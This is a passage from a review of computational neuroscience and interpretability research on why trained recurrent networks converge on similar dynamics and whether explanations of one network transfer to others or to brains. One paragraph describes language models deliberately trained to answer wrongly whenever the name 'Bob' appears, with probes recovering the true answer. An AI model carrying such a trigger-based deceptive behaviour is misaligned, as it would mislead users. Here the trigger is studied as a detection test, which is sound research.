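If the hardness of a task does not explain why wide networks agree, the training method might. Nearly all the networks compared in this literature learned by gradient descent from random starting weights. If gradient descent favours one kind of solution, independently trained networks will agree even when the task allows others.

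Training more networks in the same way cannot show whether their agreement comes from the task or from the training method. If 40 networks all form line attractors, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the procedure produces something else less than about 7 per cent of the time. Other solutions could exist even if the procedure never produces them. In the rat study, for example, the trained networks clustered near one mechanism, although networks built to use the others also worked. A network that solves the task without a property would show that the task does not force that property. To show that training favours the property, we need a task that networks could solve equally well with or without it.

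### Shared attractors that the task does not require

In *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*, Turner and Barak (2023) designed tasks that leave this choice open. They trained each network jointly on two tasks, each with its own input and output channel. Depending on the task, the network had to hold one of two values between input pulses, hold a continuous quantity, or oscillate. In the "gated" and "orthogonal" settings, each trial involved only one task. The error in the gated setting counted only that task's output, while the orthogonal setting also required the other output to stay at zero. In the "parallel" setting, both tasks ran within the same trial.

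Two one-bit memories, A and B, show how the demands differ:

| Setting | Outputs (A, B) that the network must be able to hold | Fewest states that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | (±1, anything) and (anything, ±1) | 2 |
| Orthogonal | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 4 |
| Parallel | (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 |

In the gated setting, the network can use two states, one where both outputs are +1 and one where both are −1, but four states would work equally well. Any network that solves the orthogonal version also solves the gated one, because the gated error doesn't count the output that must be zero in the orthogonal version.

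Gated networks nevertheless used the same region of activity space for both tasks, even when one task needed fixed points and the other a limit cycle. In nearly all of them, a linear classifier failed to separate the activity of the two tasks. Orthogonal networks developed separate attractors, and their recurrent matrices had more unstable eigenvalues. Turner and Barak use "simplicity bias" for the tendency to form the simplest dynamical structure that suffices for all the tasks.

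Networks first trained in the orthogonal setting kept their separate attractors when training continued in the gated setting with added noise. Gated training therefore preserves separate attractors that already exist, though it rarely produces them from random starting weights.

The order in which attractors form may explain why. At first, zero is the only stable state, and the network returns to it after the inputs of either task. Training strengthens the recurrent feedback until zero becomes unstable and a pair of stable points appears, as in the one-unit memory when its weight rises above 1. The inputs of both tasks then drive the network to one of these two points. The gradient for a recurrent weight is proportional to the activity of the sending unit, so further training mostly changes the dynamics around states the network already visits. If the first pair is enough for both tasks,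 the error disappears before a second pair forms.

Turner and Barak observed this in networks with a rank-2 recurrent matrix. In the parallel setting, two eigenvalues became unstable one after the other, and the error fell each time, leaving four stable points. In the gated setting, one unstable eigenvalue was enough. With two to six one-bit tasks, the number of unstable eigenvalues grew with the number of tasks in the orthogonal and parallel settings but stayed at one in the gated setting.

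### Why training changes the dynamics in only a few ways

Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *KPFlow*, look for the cause of a related effect, which they call dynamic collapse: gradient descent tends to leave a network with low-dimensional activity organised around attractors. They write the effect of one training step on the hidden states as

δz = −P K P*(Err),

where Err contains the error signals at every moment of every trial, and δz is the resulting change in the hidden states. The operator P* carries the errors backwards through time and gives, for each moment, the direction in which the state should change. K combines all these desired changes into a single change of the weights, then computes how the new weights alter the update at each moment. P carries these alterations forwards through the trial.

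K is the bottleneck, because the network uses the same weights at every moment. Suppose a network has 100 units, its activity varies along three directions, and its input varies along two. Any small change in its weights adds a weighted sum of the same five signals to each unit's update. If reducing the error requires opposite corrections at steps 12 and 13, but the five signals hardly differ between those steps, no such change can make both. In general, the effective rank of K in a vanilla RNN is at most the effective dimension of the activity plus that of the input.

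To test this, Hazelden and colleagues trained 500 RNNs on MemoryPro, the task of storing a direction through a delay, and varied the scale of the initial recurrent weights. Networks with large initial weights start out chaotic. In one of them, 95 per cent of the variance in activity before training was spread over about 40 dimensions. Training typically produced a low-dimensional ring of fixed points at every initial scale. The effective rank of K was only about 7 even at the largest scale, while that of P was high throughout training.

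This argument explains why the solutions are low-dimensional better than it explains why they use fixed points. A limit cycle can fit in two dimensions, so a few low-dimensional corrections could produce one just as well. Many low-rank steps can also add up to a high-rank change if their directions vary during training. The argument doesn't fully separate training from the task either. Before training, the main components of K reflected the task's inputs, so a task with richer inputs should widen the bottleneck.

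A second experiment shows that the two causes can be closely connected. Hazelden and colleagues trained 20 GRUs on four tasks that differed in whether the stimulus stayed on and whether the response had to go towards or away from it. All 20 learned to group the tasks by response rule, at around the same point in training. Well before this grouping appeared in the networks' activity, the corrections prompted by one task's errors were already most similar to those from the task with the same rule. The tasks determined which corrections were similar, and gradient descent turned that similarity into shared activity.

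### How the starting weights select a solution

The influence of the starting weights is easier to follow in a linear network. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, fed noise into such a network and trained it to output a leaky running total, in which an input from t time units ago has weight e^(−c*t). An exact solution must contain a mode that decays at the rate c*, because no finite sum of exponentials with other rates equals e^(−c*t) at all times. The task therefore fixes one eigenvalue and leaves the others free. An approximate solution can combine several modes.

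When the initial weights are small, training builds a single slow mode. Let u be the vector of input weights, v the vector of readout weights and s the training time. Early in training,

du/ds ≈ a v and dv/ds ≈ a u,

with the same constant a. The sum u + v therefore grows as e^(as), while the difference u − v shrinks as e^(−as). By as = 3, the sum is 20 times as large as at the start and the difference a twentieth as large, so the two vectors point in almost the same direction. The recurrent matrix gains a rank-1 term along this direction. In an example with c* = 0.2, the corresponding eigenvalue rose to about 0.8, while the others stayed within about 0.2 of zero.

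With large initial weights, the range of eigenvalues may already include the value the task needs. The network can then learn lazily, using modes already present in its random weights. This fits the earlier finding that stronger feature learning makes dynamics more similar.

The scale of the readout weights matters too. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2024) call dynamics aligned when the readout points along the directions in which activity varies most, and oblique when it is nearly perpendicular to them. The size of an output is ρ‖w‖‖x‖, where w is the vector of readout weights, x is the activity and ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. If the output has to be 1 and the activity has size 10, readout weights of size 0.1 require ρ = 1, while readout weights of size 10 require ρ = 0.01.

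Across tasks, networks that started with small output weights became aligned, and those that started with large ones became oblique. Schuessler and colleagues added noise during training, which kept the size of the activity similar across networks. Without noise, large output weights could lead to solutions that were neither aligned nor oblique, but these were unstable. A laboratory that always starts with small output weights could therefore find aligned dynamics in every network and wrongly conclude that the task requires them.

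### Training a network to avoid the usual solution

These studies show that training favors some solutions over others, but most of their networks still store information in attractors. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, which preceded their work on efficient memories, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) tried to push networks away from attractors altogether. They trained a reference network normally, then trained a second, "alt-1", with an added penalty for resembling the first. They trained a third, "alt-2", with penalties for resembling either of the other two.

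The penalty is based on linear predictivity. If X and Y contain the firing rates of two networks, with one row per moment, then

r²(X, Y) = 1 − min over M of ‖XM − Y‖² / ‖Y‖².

The score is 1 if some matrix M turns X into Y exactly, and 0 if no linear map helps. Qian and Pehlevan use the new network's activity as X and the reference network's as Y, because with the opposite choice a network could score low while keeping the old solution. Suppose the reference network's activity consists of one signal with variance 1, and the new network copies that signal and adds an unrelated one with variance 100. Predicting the new network from the reference would explain only 1 part in 101 of the variance, a score of about 0.01. Predicting the reference from the new network would give a score of 1, because the new network contains the whole reference signal. CKA would also be about 0.01 in this example,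 so a penalty on CKA wouldn't rule out such a copy either.

The score excludes the part of each network's activity that its own readout uses. Two networks that solve the task must produce almost the same output, so this part of one network's activity can be predicted from the other's. Penalising that predictability would work against solving the task.

For comparison, they trained 40 ordinary networks on each task, with ten random seeds at each of four initial scales from 0.01 to 1.5. On context-dependent integration, all 40 learned the usual pair of approximate line attractors, one for each context. Under DSA, these networks clustered somewhat by initial scale, but the penalised networks were much further from these clusters than the clusters were from one another.

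The alternatives kept information in moving activity:

- On context-dependent integration, both alternatives oscillated, and neither moved along a line of slow points. In alt-1, the two contexts produced trajectories of different shapes in overlapping regions, so a linear decoder could no longer identify the context accurately but a nonlinear one could.
- On the flip-flop task, alt-1 had no stable fixed points holding the eight outputs. Alt-2 had fixed points at all eight corners of the cube, but they were unstable.
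- On MemoryPro, the ring of fixed points gave way in alt-1 to a line of unstable ones. The activity rotated during the delay, and the direction in activity space that encoded the remembered angle rotated with it.

A memory can last while all of a network's activity changes if it is stored as the difference between two quantities that change at the same rate. Suppose two clock hands each advance 10 degrees per step, and one starts 60 degrees ahead of the other. After 30 steps, both have moved 300 degrees and the difference is still 60. Reading out that difference requires products of the two hands' coordinates, which a linear decoder cannot form. Qian and Pehlevan compare their solutions to a theory by Park and colleagues in which the phase difference between two oscillations stores a memory in this way, but they do not show that their networks use exactly this scheme.

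### What the alternatives cost

Under conditions seen in training, the ordinary networks usually performed better. The flip-flop alternatives, for example, produced small but visible output errors. In harder conditions, the alternatives sometimes performed better. Alt-2 did moderately better on context-dependent integration when the input was very noisy, and it coped with longer trials. It also did better on the flip-flop task when noise was high. On MemoryPro, alt-1 clearly outperformed the ordinary networks when noise was high and the delay took up most of the trial, but did clearly worse when the delay was short. Alt-2 never outperformed the ordinary networks on MemoryPro, and Qian and Pehlevan conclude that it had not learned that task as well.

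The results show that networks can perform these tasks over finite trials without the attractors that nearly everyone finds. The agreement among ordinary networks, including the shared topology in the 2019 survey, therefore cannot come from the task alone. But the task may still contribute, because the alternatives required an explicit penalty and make larger errors. If degenerate solutions must perform equally well, the alternatives do not fully qualify, and a stricter limit on error might exclude them. Their advantages under noise are also uncertain, because Qian and Pehlevan describe only one alt-1 and one alt-2 network for each task.

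### Changing the dynamics while keeping the output

The defence is harder to maintain if a network can lose its attractors without losing accuracy. Hessian Null Space Continuation (HNC), which Huang and colleagues introduced in their 2026 paper on traversing the solution space, tests this by starting from a trained network and holding its outputs almost constant on a fixed set of inputs. The loss that it keeps low is

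L(θ) = ½ · mean of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖²,

where θ₀ contains the trained weights, θ the current ones, and f gives the outputs for input x. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, shows how quickly the outputs change in each direction of weight space. HNC takes a step along directions in which they barely change, uses gradient descent to undo any small change that does occur, and recomputes the flat directions as it moves.

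A model with weights u and v and output uvx starts at u = v = 1. For inputs whose mean square is 1, the Hessian there has eigenvalue 2 along (1, 1) and eigenvalue 0 along (1, −1). A step along the flat direction to (1.1, 0.9) lowers the product uv only to 0.99. The correction then moves the weights to about (1.104, 0.905), where the product is 1 again. The flat direction has turned slightly there, so the next step follows the curve uv = 1, and repeated steps can move the weights far from the start.

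On the flip-flop task, the researchers applied HNC to five vanilla networks, each with 4,611 parameters. The network without fixed points described earlier came from an undirected walk, which follows flat directions with no other objective. Its state kept moving within eight separate clusters, one for each memory, mostly along directions that don't affect the readout. By both CKA and DSA, the undirected walks ended no further from the original network than independently trained networks are from one another. Fixed points can therefore disappear without either measure showing more than the ordinary variation between seeds.

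The researchers also steered the walks to maximise either CKA distance or DSA distance from the original. These walks changed the number of fixed points and produced differences far larger than those between seeds. All the networks stayed almost perfectly accurate on ordinary trials, but the CKA-steered network recovered less well when its hidden state was perturbed, and the DSA-steered network's memory drifted during long gaps. As pulses got weaker, the undirected and DSA-steered networks started making errors before the original did.

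Another 8,000 steps of ordinary training, using stochastic gradient descent on the task, left the steered networks about as different from the original as before. Turner and Barak's separate attractors also survived retraining. Both results suggest that the simplicity bias mainly affects which solution a network reaches from random weights, and has much less effect once the network has reached one. The evidence is limited, however, because a network with almost no error has almost no gradient to change its weights. Much longer training, or a penalty on large weights, might still bring back the usual solution.

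A continuous path of low error also connects HNC's alternatives to the usual solution, unlike some of the separate islands in the two-neuron network. By contrast, when penalised training was compared with HNC on the flip-flop task, its error rose above HNC's limit within the first 20 steps, and the network gained most of its dissimilarity before the error came back down.

Penalised training can still reach full accuracy. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues alternated HNC with training new networks from scratch, penalising each for dynamical similarity to every network found so far. The first two retrained networks matched the original's accuracy and had no stable fixed points. Networks without stable fixed points therefore do not necessarily perform worse, although Qian and Pehlevan's alternatives did.

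### What the flip-flop task still forces

A flip-flop network that could hold its outputs indefinitely would need at least eight separate sets of states, with at least one for each combination of output signs. Because tanh keeps the activity bounded, the state must eventually settle into a set that it doesn't leave while the network holds a combination. The sets for different combinations cannot overlap, because the readout gives only one output for each state. Each set could be a point, a cycle or something more complicated. Ordinary training produces points, while the eight clusters in the undirected HNC network look like another way to meet the same requirement.

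A finite trial does not require even this much. In the HNC experiments, each channel received a pulse with probability 0.3 per step, so after a pulse it had only a 0.08 per cent chance of going 20 steps without another. In Qian and Pehlevan's version, the pulse probability was 0.1 and that chance was 12 per cent. Networks in the HNC experiments rarely had to hold a bit for long, so training barely penalized slow drift. When pulses became rarer, the DSA-steered network was the first to lose accuracy. Repeating the experiment with long, unpredictable gaps between pulses would show which alternatives remain when the task requires a lasting memory.

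### Larger networks and other architectures

Huang and colleagues also applied HNC to a vision transformer, an image classifier with 22 million parameters and no recurrence. Changing its weights by 1.3 per cent lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, by less than one percentage point. The changed model's representations were less similar to the original's, as measured by CKA, than those of seven other trained models and even those of an untrained one.

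For agents trained by reinforcement learning, HNC preserved an estimate of the reward instead of the outputs, so the agents' behaviour could change. Before HNC, one recurrent network trained to find the source of an odour plume surged upwind into the plume. After HNC, it followed the plume's edge, with no loss of reward.

They used convolutional image classifiers to measure how many directions in weight space around a solution leave the loss nearly unchanged. The share of these directions grew with network width and shrank as the number of image classes rose. Wider networks therefore seem to have more alternative solutions nearby, even though independently trained RNNs have more similar dynamics when they are wider. Huang and colleagues suggest that as networks grow, the set of solutions expands but training selects a narrower part of it.

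If this also holds for RNNs, wide networks agree because of the training method, not because there are few solutions. But a flat direction need not lead to a new mechanism. For example, changing the incoming weights of a unit with no outgoing connections doesn't change the computation. One could test the suggestion directly by measuring flat directions in RNNs of different widths and following them to see whether the fixed points change.

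## What an explanation of one trained network says about another

Researchers who explain one trained network usually want to apply the explanation to others they haven't examined. The case for doing so gets weaker at each step from a network with different starting weights, to one with a different architecture, to one trained by a different method, to a brain. If training selects a narrow part of a large set of solutions, networks trained the same way can have similar solutions, yet this similarity is little evidence about a network trained differently.

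### Another network from the same recipe

Call the combination of task, architecture and training procedure a recipe. Suppose a researcher trains n networks from one recipe with different random seeds, and all n show the same type of solution. If the recipe produces other types with probability p, the chance of seeing none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5 per cent or more is

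p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of other types.

| Networks examined, all of one type | Upper bound on the share of other types |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

A single network is therefore almost no evidence of how common its type is. One exception among 30 networks would raise the bound from 9.5 to about 15 per cent. The formula also assumes that the researcher would recognise another type if one appeared. If the analysis detects other types only half the time, the bound for 30 networks doubles to 19 per cent. This is a realistic worry because two of the common types in Turner and colleagues' interval reproduction task differ only after the output pulse.

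The bound applies only to networks produced by the same recipe. One type of solution appeared in none of the 400 vanilla networks that Turner and colleagues trained on interval reproduction, so the upper bound on its frequency under that recipe is 0.75 per cent. Changing the architecture to a GRU was enough to make it the most common type.

Networks trained with one recipe also share any bias in that recipe, so they are not independent evidence about what the task requires. Suppose ten laboratories each use their own recipe, and each finds the same single type in 30 networks. For predicting what other recipes would produce, the sample size is closer to ten than to 300, and the upper bound on the share of networks of another type is 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Even 26 per cent is optimistic, because it treats the ten recipes as a random sample of all possible ones, when in practice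 nearly all of them would use gradient descent from random starting weights.

There is good evidence that networks trained from different seeds share the same fixed-point topology on the flip-flop and sine-wave tasks, and an approximate line attractor on context-dependent integration. On the timing tasks, a few types of solution cover most networks, but no single type is a safe guess for a new network. If four types have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the chance that two networks have the same type is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 30 per cent. Numerical details carry over less well than types, and networks with the same type of solution can differ, for example, in their second-largest eigenvalue and in their errors outside the training range.

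### Another architecture

The 2019 survey by Maheswaranathan and colleagues gives the best evidence that a topology found in one architecture also applies to another. Its results also show where a more detailed explanation would not apply to both. The vanilla and gated networks both store the total roughly along a line, but only the vanilla networks store it in one mode.

An explanation of one trained network may not hold for another if the two differ in gating or activation function. Gates can give a network more slow directions than the task needs, and the activation function can rule out some solutions, as ReLU seemed to do with limit cycles in the two-neuron task. Before applying an explanation to a new architecture, a researcher should therefore check whether it depends on the gating or the activation function.

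### Recurrent language models

The same question arises for language models, on a larger scale. Most of them are transformers, which compare the current token (a word or part of a word) directly with earlier ones. Mamba and RWKV are recurrent alternatives that compress the text so far into a state of fixed size. If explanations carried over between these architectures, the extensive research on transformers would also apply to recurrent models.

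In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia, a transformer with 160 million parameters, with a Mamba model of 130 million. Both models were trained on the same text and used the same tokenizer. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders to rewrite each layer's activity as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. They then ran both models on a million tokens and matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature that correlated with it most strongly.

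The best matches between features in the two architectures had an average correlation of 0.74. Matching Pythia to a second Pythia with a different seed gave 0.76, and training a second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia gave 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore seemed to lower the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. Matching individual neurons instead of features showed almost no similarity between the two architectures.

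The gap between 0.74 and 0.76 probably understates the effect of architecture. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia 12, so each Pythia feature had 589,824 possible matches in Mamba but 294,912 in the second Pythia. Having more possible matches can only raise the best correlation. The closest matches were also mostly simple features that respond to a single token, which we might expect in any model trained on the same text. More complex features matched less closely.

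Wang and colleagues also compared how the two models continue a repeated pattern. When a text contains A followed by B and later repeats A, both models tend to predict B. To find out how Mamba does this, they replaced selected internal signals with signals from an altered text and measured how much the prediction of B weakened. Replacing the state in layer 17 weakened the prediction most. Information about A and B entered that state one token after B, through an operation that mixes neighbouring tokens.

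Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same algorithm, except that Mamba has a delay they did not find in transformers. A researcher who relied on the transformer account and altered the input to Mamba's state at B would have seen little effect, because the important position was the next one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of mechanisms was only qualitative.

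Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested whether methods of analysis also transfer, by applying three methods from transformer research to Mamba and RWKV. One was steering, which adds a vector to a model's activity to make a behaviour more or less likely. The vector was the average activity on examples with the behaviour minus the average on examples without it. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and at most 0.2 in a similar transformer. Adding a vector to the recurrent state also worked, but combining the two gave only slightly more control.

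In another test, they trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear classifiers trained to read the right answer from the model's activity on "Alice" prompts could often still read it on "Bob" prompts. This worked in Mamba much as it did in the transformer. The third method, the tuned lens, uses a linear map fitted at each layer to predict the next token. The predictions improved with depth, as they do in transformers.

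These results show that the methods transfer, but not that the models share mechanisms, because Paulo and colleagues computed new steering vectors, classifiers and linear maps for each model. Similarly, a search for fixed points works on every vanilla RNN, even when it finds different fixed points in two networks. The largest model Paulo and colleagues studied had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the methods may not work on much larger recurrent models.

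Evidence from small tasks gives less support for applying an explanation of one network to another. In Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino's experiment with two remembered angles, the RNN's geometry stayed much the same during the delay, while the state-space model's changed. Mamba is a state-space model, so even if it has similar features to another language model, the two may store information over time differently.

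### Another training method

Changing the training method can change even the fixed-point topology of a network's solution. Researchers produced flip-flop networks without the usual stable points by penalising similarity to an ordinary network, or by moving an ordinary network's weights along directions that barely affect its output. Routine training choices can also affect the solution, such as the learning rate in the delay tasks that Kurtkaya and colleagues studied.

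In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained ten ordinary RNNs to reproduce the hand movements of monkeys reaching for targets. They trained ten more with an added term in the error that pushed their activity away from that of the ordinary networks. The two groups produced very similar movements, but strengthening the added term made their activity harder to align. Training also changed the weights of the networks trained with it in more varied ways and along more dimensions.

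Some conclusions hold for any training method because they can be deduced from the task and the class of network. For example, any linear network that solves Bordelon and colleagues' leaky integration task exactly must contain a particular decay rate, and a flip-flop network needs at least eight separate sets of states to hold its outputs forever. These conclusions are less specific than the explanations researchers usually want. The flip-flop network's sets of states, for instance, need not be fixed points.

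### From a network to a brain

A brain differs from a trained network in both its architecture and how it learned, so inferring from a network to a brain combines the risks of the previous two steps. Experimenters usually support this inference by showing that the network's activity resembles neural recordings. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) argue that this often leads to the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If a model works as the brain does, its activity should match brain data, but we can't conclude from a match that the model works as the brain does.

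Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two clocks that look identical and show the same time. One runs on clockwork and the other is digital, so we can't learn how one works by opening the other. This is an example of multiple realizability, the principle that different mechanisms can perform the same function. Guest and Martin also find that researchers treat failures inconsistently. When a network misclassifies an image that no person would get wrong, researchers usually propose changes to the network and rarely conclude that its earlier matches with human data were misleading.

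A match can still be evidence for a mechanism, to the extent that rival mechanisms would have been unlikely to produce it. Suppose a line attractor and an amplifying chain start out equally likely. If low-dimensional activity has a probability of 0.95 under the line attractor and 0.9 under the chain, observing it raises the probability of a line attractor only from 50 to 51 per cent. If a small push to the state has a 0.9 probability of persisting under the line attractor and 0.1 under the chain, seeing it persist would, on its own, raise the probability from 50 to 90 per cent. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) draws a similar distinction for whole-brain models. Agreement with recordings shows that a mechanism is compatible with them and perhaps sufficient to produce them, but it doesn't identify the actual cause.

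Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, are more optimistic about network models because they start from the differences between animals. No two monkeys have identical visual systems, so a neuroscientist who explains "the" monkey visual system already ignores some differences. They propose that a model must be runnable, meaning that it performs the task on new inputs and predicts how the target system behaves. It must also map onto an animal's brain through the same kind of transformation that maps one animal's brain onto another's.

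The second condition sets a fair standard for accuracy. If one animal's neurons predict another's with a correlation of 0.7, a model that also reaches 0.7 predicts them as well as another member of the species does, and we shouldn't mark it down for falling short of 1. The condition also excludes some accurate models. Cao and Yamins discuss a seven-layer network that closely reproduces how a single cortical neuron turns inputs into outputs, but they reject it as a mechanistic model because its layers don't correspond to anything in the cell.

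Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, put the proposal into practice by looking for the strictest class of transformations that still maps one subject's responses onto another's as accurately as possible. One population they tested was a set of image-recognition networks that differed only in their random seeds. In the middle layers, a linear map predicted one network's activity from another's only moderately well, but the summed inputs to the units, before the activation function, were almost linearly related.

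To predict one network's activity from another's, one study undid the first network's activation function, applied a linear map and then reapplied the function. This predicted the second network's activity about as well as a much more flexible seven-layer network could, and it distinguished the layers better than an ordinary linear map did. Networks trained from different seeds can therefore look more different than they are if we fit the linear map to their activity after the activation function instead of before it. These networks were feedforward, however, so the result doesn't show how similar the dynamics of two recurrent networks would be.

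Recurrent networks also raise a problem for the proposal. Pagan, Tang and colleagues constructed networks that ignored irrelevant evidence by different mechanisms, yet the networks' average activity closely resembled the same recordings. A transformation fitted to average activity could probably map any of these networks onto a rat. The rats also seemed to differ in how quickly context took effect. Defining the target as what all the animals share leaves out the differences the study was meant to explain. Cao and Yamins allow for this when they mention the option of building a separate model for each individual.

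### What animals of one species share

Safaie and colleagues measured how similar neural activity is across animals performing the same movements. They recorded from the motor cortex of three monkeys reaching for eight targets. They reduced each session's activity to ten dimensions, then aligned sessions from different monkeys using canonical correlation analysis, the alignment step of SVCCA. The aligned activity correlated almost as well between monkeys as between two sets of trials from one monkey. Activity was also much more similar between different monkeys making the same movements than within one monkey performing two related tasks.

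The researchers then trained a decoder to predict one monkey's hand movements from its aligned activity and tested it on another monkey. It did nearly as well as a decoder trained and tested on the same animal. The alignment also worked while monkeys were planning a reach but not yet moving, so sensory feedback from the moving arm can't fully explain the similarity. Activity was also similar across four mice that reached for a joystick, both in motor cortex and in the striatum, an evolutionarily older structure. The correlations in motor cortex were lower than in the monkeys, probably because the mice moved less consistently. *Conserved structures of neural activity in sensorimotor cortex of freely moving rats* extends decoding across subjects to animals that move freely.

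Safaie and colleagues call these patterns preserved dynamics, but their alignment, like SVCCA, doesn't depend on the order of the states in time, so it doesn't test whether the same update rule produced both recordings. A decoder that works on a second animal shows that the activity carries the same information about movement, but the two circuits could still generate that activity in different ways.

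The main monkey result rests on 126 comparisons between sessions but only three monkeys, which also limits the conclusion. To estimate how common their shared pattern is among monkeys in general, we should use the table's entry for n = 3, which gives an upper bound of 63 per cent. Members of a species also share a developmental programme and have similar limbs, which are separate reasons to expect agreement here. Safaie and colleagues expect less agreement in regions such as frontal cortex, partly because animals may use different hidden strategies for the same cognitive task. Most of the RNN studies model cognitive tasks, so the evidence from motor cortex gives them limited support.

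### Does a shared description explain a single decision?

Philosophers disagree about whether a description that holds for every network that solves a task can explain what one of those networks does. On the strict mechanist view, which Cao and Yamins trace to Kaplan and Craver, a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts of the system and its equations to causal relations among them. A description that leaves out how a particular network ignores irrelevant evidence would then be at best an incomplete explanation of that network.

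Others think that leaving out such details can improve an explanation. *Explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2020) opposes treating psychological models as mechanistic ones. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* reports that some defenders of deep networks in the debate over vision describe them as "runnable abstractions" and others as "minimal models". A minimal model explains a behaviour that many systems share by showing that their differences don't affect it. The comparison between trained networks and universality classes in physics relies on the same idea.

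The small context-dependent networks from earlier show what each side gets right. In these networks, the state's position on a line determines the choice, with negative positions meaning left. An irrelevant pulse eventually has no effect in any of the networks, but it first moves the position by +0.5 with selection vector modulation and by −0.5 with direct input modulation. In both cases the displacement halves at every step.

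Suppose the relevant evidence has brought both networks to −0.3, and an irrelevant pulse arrives three steps before the decision. By the time of the decision, the displacement it caused has shrunk to about 0.06, so the positions are −0.24 and −0.36 and both networks choose left. "Each network added up the relevant evidence, which favoured left" explains both decisions. If the pulse instead arrives at the moment of decision, the positions are +0.2 and −0.8, so the first network chooses right and the second left. To explain the first network's choice, we have to mention that an irrelevant pulse briefly pushes its state to the right.

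However, we don't need its full mechanism. A network with indirect input modulation would also be at +0.2 and choose right, so the explanation can leave open which of the two mechanisms the network uses. The mechanist is right that the description common to all three networks fails for the late pulse, but a complete account of one network would, as the defender of abstraction argues, include details that make no difference to the choice.

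How much detail an explanation needs depends on which alternatives we ask about. The shared description is enough to tell us what would have happened with different relevant evidence and no late pulses. To know what would have happened with a different late pulse, we also need to know how irrelevant inputs fade. Cao and Yamins make the compatible point that an abstraction can predict a capacity well enough until we ask about finer details of performance.

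### Testing an explanation on a second network

We can measure how far an explanation of one network applies to another by using it to predict something about the second network before analysing it. Predicting behaviour on ordinary trials is a weak test, because any network that has learned the task will do well on them. Predicting errors outside the training range, responses to perturbations or the effects of removing a mode is more demanding.

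The two earlier networks store a value with eigenvalues of 0.999 and 1.001. If we use the amount that the first still holds after 200 steps to predict the amount in the second, we will be badly wrong. The prediction would succeed if we carried over only the form of the explanation, that the stored value changes by a constant factor at every step, and measured that factor in the second network on short trials. A report of successful transfer should therefore state which numbers the researcher carried over and which came from the second network.

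To compare the effects of a perturbation in two networks, we have to identify the same direction in both, and matching unit numbers is not enough. In the earlier network D, a push of (0, 1) halves at every step, but in its sheared copy N = [[0.9, 1], [0, 0.5]], the same push is temporarily amplified. If we instead define the direction by its role, as the mode that halves at every step, the matching push in N is (−2.5, 1). A linear map fitted to recordings from both networks could supply this direction, but the fit will be least reliable where activity has little variance, and in an amplifying chain, the directions that matter most for the memory have little variance.

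We can remove a mode from a linear network with recurrent matrix J by subtracting λrℓᵀ from J, where λ is the mode's eigenvalue and r and ℓ are its right and left eigenvectors, scaled so that ℓ·r = 1. This sets the eigenvalue to zero and leaves the other modes intact. If a network integrates with one mode, removing that mode would erase its response to past pulses. If a gated network spreads its response equally over four modes, removing one would leave three quarters of the response. Predicting a total loss in the gated network from the first network's result would therefore be badly wrong, even if both networks appear to have a line attractor.

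No published study seems to have made all three predictions for a second recurrent network, though some have done part of this. Maheswaranathan and colleagues removed modes from many networks, but they calculated the effects from each network's own modes. The rat study by Pagan, Tang and colleagues came closer to testing transfer by predicting how neural and behavioural differences between rats would correspond. Like the constant-factor prediction, this prediction reused the form of an explanation, accumulation along a line, but took the numbers from each animal.

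A fair score would compare the transferred prediction with two others. One is a baseline that uses no explanation, such as the average behaviour of networks built and trained the same way. The other uses a full analysis of the second network. If the baseline's error is 0.10, the full analysis's is 0.02 and the transferred explanation's is 0.04, the transferred explanation has achieved 0.06 of a possible improvement of 0.08, or 75 per cent. A score near zero would mean that the explanation adds little or nothing to the baseline. A full analysis of a brain is not yet available, so predictions from one animal to another would have to provide the upper standard, as Cao and Yamins propose.
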